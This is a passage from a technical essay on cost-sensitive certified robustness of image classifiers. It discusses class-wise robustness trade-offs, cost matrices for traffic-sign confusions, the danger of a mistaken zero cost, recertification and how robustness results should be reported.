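| 10 | 84.1% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| 50 | 93.1% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 60.9% | 56.9% |

The last column follows from the other two, since every class has the same number of test images.

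Later work found a much better rate of exchange. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, noticed that a class is hard to protect mainly because of its neighbours. When they trained a network on cats and four other kinds of animal, cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five. With four classes of non-animals instead, cats had the highest. Their method therefore takes robustness from similar classes:

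1. Train the network on attacked images for a while, and record how much probability it gives each class on images of every other class.
2. For each pair of classes, move training weight from the easier class to the harder one. The more the network confuses the two, the more weight moves.
3. Continue training, using each class's weight to scale both its loss and its perturbation budget ε.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy for the weakest class rose from 21.3% to 30.5%, while the average fell only from 49.8% to 49.1%. The other classes lost about 2 points each, compared with about 10 in Benz and colleagues' experiment, although the networks and attacks differed. An earlier method that also averages the network's parameters during training raised both figures, to 27.6% and 50.8%. Developers can therefore increase overall robustness as well as shift it between classes. On CIFAR-100, the weakest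 class gained only one point, from 1.3% to 2.3%, so some classes may stay weak however much accuracy developers give up on the others.

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) report that more robust models have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. They computed a certified score for each class in 22 models, and two ImageNet models scored zero, to three decimal places, on viaducts. A larger gap does not show that the strong classes gained at the expense of the weak ones, because the CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap scores lower on every class than the model with the largest gap. The five highest-scoring CIFAR-10 models have the most even class scores relative to their average.

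Lee and colleagues' finding matters for cost matrices because dangerous confusions often involve classes that look alike. Moving the boundary between two similar classes makes one more robust and the other less so. This is worthwhile when only one direction of confusion is harmful. If both are, as with two speed limits, the designer has to improve robustness some other way.

Robustness should go where it prevents the most harm, so the conclusion that it should go "where harm is greatest" also needs correcting. Zhang and Evans's baseline network, trained to resist all confusions, left 0.26% of handwritten 1s uncertified against being read as 9, and 10% of 9s uncertified against being read as 4. Even if reading a 1 as a 9 did ten times as much harm as reading a 9 as a 4, there would be more to gain from protecting the 9s.

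### When the attacker wants something else

Zhang and Evans's costs describe harm to the deployer, while Xin and colleagues' zeros describe the attacker's incentives, and the two can differ. For example, a clinic that earns money from each operation gains when a classifier labels a benign growth malignant, but a designer worried about missed cancers might set that confusion to zero.

Game-theoretic studies of attacks on classifiers differ in how they relate the attacker's gain to the defender's loss. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) uses a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) sets the attacker's reward equal to the defender's loss from an attack for simplicity, and notes that the results extend to cases where they differ. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*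 (2021) gives each side its own initial costs, running costs and rewards.

If the matrix records harm, a certificate holds whatever the attacker wants, because it limits the harm that any permitted change can cause. A matrix based on guesses about motives loses this advantage, because one unexpected motive is enough to make it wrong. Motives are more useful for deciding which attacks to test first.

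Benz and colleagues warn that an attacker can also concentrate on the weakest class, which is especially dangerous if that class is "human" in a self-driving car's classifier. In their network, an attacker who chooses a picture of a cat faces a robust accuracy below 19%, not the average of 48.8%.

### One wrong zero

The severity table for German signs has a doubtful zero for reading "give way" as "priority road". A made-up classifier with three classes shows how much harm such a zero can do. For a true "give way" sign, the cost matrix has a 10 for "60 limit" and, by mistake, a 0 for "priority road".

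Suppose that under noise with σ = 0.5, the network answers "give way" 55% of the time, "priority road" 43% and "60 limit" 2%. The groupwise radius considers only harmful targets, so it is

0.25 × (0.126 + 2.054) = 0.54

If the designer corrects the zero, "priority road" joins the harmful set and the radius becomes

0.25 × (0.126 + 0.176) = 0.08

The certificate for 0.54 is valid, so no change of that size can turn the sign into a 60 limit. But a change of 0.1 might turn it into a priority road sign, and the car would then drive into the junction without giving way.

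Training can widen the difference, because a network can reduce Zhang and Evans's loss by moving probability from "60 limit" to "priority road". If the shares become 55%, 44.9% and 0.1%, the reported radius rises from 0.54 to 0.80, while the radius with the correct matrix falls from 0.08 to 0.06.

Errors in the other entries do less damage. If the designer writes 5 instead of 10, the target stays in the harmful set and the groupwise radius is the same. If the designer marks a harmless confusion as harmful, the certificate becomes smaller than necessary but still rules out everything it should. Designers should therefore start with a positive cost everywhere and enter a zero only when somebody can defend it. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* likewise recommends pessimistic ratings when experts may disagree. However, a matrix without zeros protects against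 every confusion instead of concentrating on particular ones.

### One model, several distances

A car maker may use the same sign classifier to control the car's speed and to update a map for the road authority. Confusing two similar warning signs hardly affects the car's speed but puts an error in the map. If each task has its own distance and tolerance, the designer can treat a confusion as harmful if it exceeds the tolerance for either task. With more tasks, fewer harmless confusions remain, and the requirement approaches exact agreement.

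Distances also change after training. *SafetyLens* (2020) notes that engineers may revise an ASIL at several stages of development, and removing the driver raises the ASIL for every error that a driver used to correct.

An old certificate stays useful if every confusion it allows is still acceptable under the new distance. Otherwise the developer has to certify again, which can take little computation with randomized smoothing. The counts of labels on noisy copies don't depend on the cost matrix, so a developer who has kept them can compute a radius for a new matrix. The confidence limits must then cover all the wrong classes, not only those in the old harmful set, because otherwise someone could choose the matrix to suit the counts. For 43 classes and 100,000 noisy copies, this makes the limits only slightly wider.

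The network is harder to change. If it was trained without enough attention to a confusion between classes that has since become harmful, a new certificate will reveal the weakness but not fix it.

### Exact agreement as a default

One way to avoid all these difficulties is to keep requiring exact agreement. If f(x′) = f(x), then d(f(x), f(x′)) = 0 for every distance with d(a, a) = 0, so the model is robust at every tolerance. Nobody has to estimate harms, guess the attacker's motives or foresee later uses. Similarly, the standard certified radius for smoothing is valid under any cost matrix.

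This is a good reason to try exact agreement first, but a weaker reason to stop there, because the guarantee covers only the images that pass. If mistaking a cat for a dog is the only harmful error, exact agreement leaves more than a quarter of the cat images in one of Xin and colleagues' tests without a guarantee they could have had. A car that encounters such an image has to ignore the missing guarantee or react to a danger that may not exist.

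Using exact agreement also doesn't spare developers from choosing error costs in training and model selection. Counting all errors equally assigns them equal costs, which on the German signs would favour the network that makes more dangerous errors under attack. Exact agreement isn't available for steering angles and other continuous outputs.

The two approaches work well together. A deployed system could report the standard radius and the cost-sensitive radius separately, so users know whether a guarantee depends on the cost matrix.

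### Scores that other people can check

A private distance can make a classifier look much more robust. Zhang and Evans's baseline digit network has a robust error of 13.80% if every confusion counts, but 0.92% if only reading 0 as 2 counts. A company that sees its test results before choosing how much each confusion counts could give its model's most common confusions a weight of zero.

Even with a published formula, the ranking of models can depend on a constant that has no obviously right value. Shah and colleagues take each model's average score and subtract λ times the gap between its best and worst classes. With λ = 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model drops from second place to fifth. Their figures imply that it loses second place once λ exceeds about 0.09.

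Developers can make such scores comparable by choosing the distance before testing and using a public table where one exists. A report on robustness should include:

- **The distance.** Readers need the whole table or formula, who set it and when, and how far the raters agreed.
- **The tolerance.** Results for several values of δ make it harder to hide a convenient choice. The report should also state whether it measures from the clean prediction or the true label.
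- **The attack objective.** Readers need to know whether the attack aimed at harmful confusions or at any wrong label.
- **Exact agreement.** Results for the same images and budget show how much of the score comes from the tolerance.
- **Results for each pair of seed and target classes.** Zhang and Evans published these for all 90 pairs of digits, which lets readers apply their own costs.

Results for pairs of classes still leave out which images are vulnerable. If an attacker can get 10% of stop signs classified as a 60 limit and 10% as a 120 limit, the share at risk could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. A file with the certified radius for every image and target class would settle this, and readers could use it to test any cost matrix and tolerance. It would contain about 530,000 numbers for the 12,630 German test images, each with 42 wrong classes.
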